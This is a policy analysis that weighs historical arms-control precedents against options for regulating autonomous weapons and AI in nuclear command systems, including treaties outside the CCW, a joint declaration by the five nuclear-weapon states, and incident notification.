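An exception in the 2008 cluster munitions treaty supports the case against a ban on autonomy. The treaty permits some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". Many of the governments most worried about civilians therefore accepted automatic target detection as part of a safeguard. The exception suits a few heavy anti-tank weapons better than a drone that searches for people, but it is a good argument for judging weapons by what they attack and how reliably they do so.

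Decision-support software such as Maven is unlike anything in the table. It is not a weapon, it has many harmless uses, and it leaves no distinctive injury or wreckage. Campaigners against mines could show people a mine and the person it had maimed, but after the strike on the school in Minab, even people inside the military disagreed about how much the software had contributed.

### Which cases resemble AI in NC3?

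A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch looks similar to the ban on blinding lasers. It would be narrow and clear, and few governments seem to want to give AI that power.

Early-warning software is much more like biological weapons, because a state could work on it in secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they know about it from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". That is fair for most of its members, but too generous overall because a superpower violated it. Warning software is even harder to restrict, since governments also expect it to help their forces survive.

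The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement are better models for rivals who won't open their command centres. Both left each side's forces intact, gave officers a way to explain or avoid dangerous events, and needed only two governments to agree. If each nuclear-armed state independently had a 70% chance of accepting a rule, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 49% for two states, 17% for five and 4% for all nine. Real governments influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but each extra party whose consent is essential makes agreement harder.

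### Where the comparison breaks down

All six of these negotiations produced an agreement, so they can't tell us how often talks fail. Scharre and Lamberth list more cases, including many failures, such as the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow and the rules on submarine warfare that collapsed in both world wars. They also count 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, often without lasting results. Compared with that record, 13 years without a treaty on autonomous weapons is disappointing but not unusual.

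Analysts can also easily call a weapon useless after states have given it up. Blinding an enemy's soldiers, for example, would have had some military value. If analysts judge a weapon's value partly by whether a ban succeeded, they can't then use that value to explain why the ban succeeded.

Unlike the six earlier cases, AI is a general technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. States did manage to restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so they might restrict particular uses of AI. Inspectors would still struggle to check the software, so one answer is to limit things that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, with or without AI. That would be much easier to check, but Ukraine would lose weapons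 it depends on. Scharre and Lamberth offer no such answer for nuclear command, where they think a rival probably could not see whether a restriction was being followed.

Several Cold War limits also depended on the United States and the Soviet Union being concerned mainly with each other, which is no longer the case. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran, and both Washington and Moscow complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. Any limit on AI in nuclear forces would have to account for other powers from the start.

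### What do the withdrawals from the mine ban show?

The mine ban is the best evidence of what a treaty can do without the main military powers. By 2022 its 164 members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The treaty also had some influence on the United States, which never joined but promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

Five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia or its ally Belarus decided to leave it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, to take effect six months later, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Finland and Poland were to follow in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that Finland's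 withdrawal has taken effect and that its army planned to train conscripts to use mines from 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

These countries had joined the treaty knowing that Russia had not. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) recounts that most joined in the early 2000s and Finland in 2012, and that they reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The treaty kept them from having mines while they felt fairly safe, but not once they thought they might need them. The same countries would probably leave a treaty on autonomous weapons, if they joined at all.

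The withdrawals are weaker evidence against such treaties than they first appear. The five states that left made up about 3% of the 2022 membership, and all of them face the same threat. They also left openly and gave notice, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. An analysis carried by ReliefWeb, a UN information service, argues that the governments mainly wanted to show that they would do anything to defend themselves, and that mines may hurt their own citizens more than an invader. If so, the withdrawals reflect fear of Russia more than the military value of mines, but they still show that fear can drive states out of a treaty.

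Dawn reports that Ukraine has also signalled that it will withdraw. Under the treaty, a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the war ends. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would keep members bound when the rules mattered most, but would make countries under threat less willing to join. Six months' notice would also give rivals less protection than it does under the mine treaty, because a country that leaves that treaty has to make or buy new mines, while a drone's automatic targeting might be turned back on with a software update.

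### A treaty negotiated outside the CCW

After the CCW's weak compromise in November 2026, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. One way is for a group of willing states to hold its own talks. Canada invited other countries to do this for landmines in October 1996, and 122 countries signed the ban fourteen months later. The other is for the General Assembly to vote to open negotiations, as it did in December 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference adopted that treaty's text the following July.

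The seven countries that led the push in Geneva, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, are the most likely organisers of talks outside the CCW. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, according to a Guardian count repeated in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres had urged the CCW's members to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". He supports the goal, but his message to the conference did not endorse leaving the CCW.

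Countries that support a treaty may not support new talks outside the CCW. The 42 countries that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025 specified "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research, and some may still prefer to wait for the expert group to finish in 2028. In 1996, by contrast, the CCW had just finished revising its rules on mines, so supporters of a ban had little reason to keep waiting for it.

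No state could veto either kind of negotiation, but the United States and Russia could discourage their allies from attending. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, the treaty wouldn't regulate their weapons. It also wouldn't cover targeting software that advises people unless negotiators widened its scope. A free-standing treaty could in principle cover nuclear-armed autonomous vehicles, which the CCW can't do, but the states likely to build them would stay out.

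This route is the most likely to produce a binding text by 2030, provided some government is willing to lead it. The campaign against mines began with far fewer supporters, so their number is not the main obstacle. The organisers would have to decide whether they want a treaty that starts without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

### A joint declaration by the five nuclear-weapon states

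In January 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". A similar joint statement on AI would require a new promise only from Russia.

Outside support is broad. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with human beings alone", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That July, Nobel laureates, religious leaders and experts from AI companies met at the Vatican and issued a "Rome Declaration" that called on governments to act. The Arms Control Association, which took part, considers a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient", and wants nuclear-weapon states to hold sustained talks on AI and nuclear risk.

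Any of the five could block the declaration. Russia might demand wider talks in return, and China would probably resist wording that covered its warning systems. So a text that all five accepted would probably leave early warning and planning unregulated, and it wouldn't bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

The 2022 statement also shows the limits of a declaration. Seven weeks after it was issued, Russia invaded Ukraine, and it made nuclear threats during the war. Russia did not break the statement's literal terms, but the statement did little to build trust among the five states. A declaration on AI is achievable if relations improve slightly, though its main use might be to make it easier to start a fuller discussion of warning systems.

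### Notice of accidents and near misses

Incident notification has the strongest precedents. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards it. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other at once if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement has no end date, and a promise to report a serious fault in warning software would extend it only a little.

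The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, and researchers at the Stockholm institute SIPRI have proposed one for India and Pakistan. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres argued more broadly that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

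The main weakness of notification is still that a government can stay silent about an incident. The Incidents at Sea agreement partly solves this problem because both crews witness the incident and the two navies review such cases at regular meetings. But a false alarm inside a warning centre has no outside witness. Notification would also not ban any weapon or use of AI.

This measure is still the most likely to help within a few years. Only a few parties need to agree to it, none of them has to give up a weapon, and both sides benefit even if they distrust each other.

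### A global framework within a year

At the Barbados summit, Guterres also asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Governments could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants supported an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

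The deadline is very ambitious. The mine ban took fourteen months, even though it covered only one kind of weapon and left out the countries least willing to give it up. American and Soviet negotiators needed seven years for their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so he will not be there to press for the framework. The United States could keep its own companies out of any scheme, and in 2025 it opposed even a UN discussion of military AI.

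Even a successful framework might not cover military AI. Guterres wants to build on two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but the General Assembly confined both to non-military uses when it created them. The European Union's AI law also exempts military systems. A framework with the same exclusion would leave out autonomous weapons, targeting software and AI in nuclear command.

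A testing regime could still help indirectly, because armed forces buy models that companies also sell to civilians. If testing showed that a model often gave different answers to the same question, a defence ministry would know this before buying it. But the ministry could ignore the result, and the version it used might behave differently from the one tested. States could plausibly agree on a short political statement by late 2027, but not on a framework with independent oversight of military AI.

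### Does it take a disaster?

Some people expect governments to act only after an accident or crisis frightens them. The hotline is the best evidence for this. In October 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his offer to remove the missiles from Cuba read out on the radio. The two governments agreed on the hotline eight months later. Repeated collisions led to the Incidents at Sea agreement, though that took several years. Scharre and Lamberth add that countries did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them.

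The other four cases fit less well. No disaster preceded the ban on blinding lasers, and the Biological Weapons Convention came after the United States decided that its own programme was not worth keeping. Mines and cluster munitions did terrible harm, but over decades, and it took organised campaigns to get treaties banning them.

Disasters also often fail to produce rules. Nearly nine months after the strike in Minab, the United States still opposed binding limits. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 could not lead to public demand for change because the Soviet Union kept it secret for years. Fear can even lead governments to abandon rules they had accepted. Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five countries to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

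A crisis seems to help arms control most when both sides feel they nearly lost control and someone has already worked out what to do. People had proposed a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis, so the governments did not have to invent one afterwards. This is a good reason to draft rules for handling incidents and a joint declaration now, even if no government is ready to sign them.

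Waiting for a shock to persuade everyone would be reckless with nuclear weapons, since that shock might be a nuclear attack made by accident. A near miss would be a far better warning, but other governments can learn from it only if the country that had it tells them.
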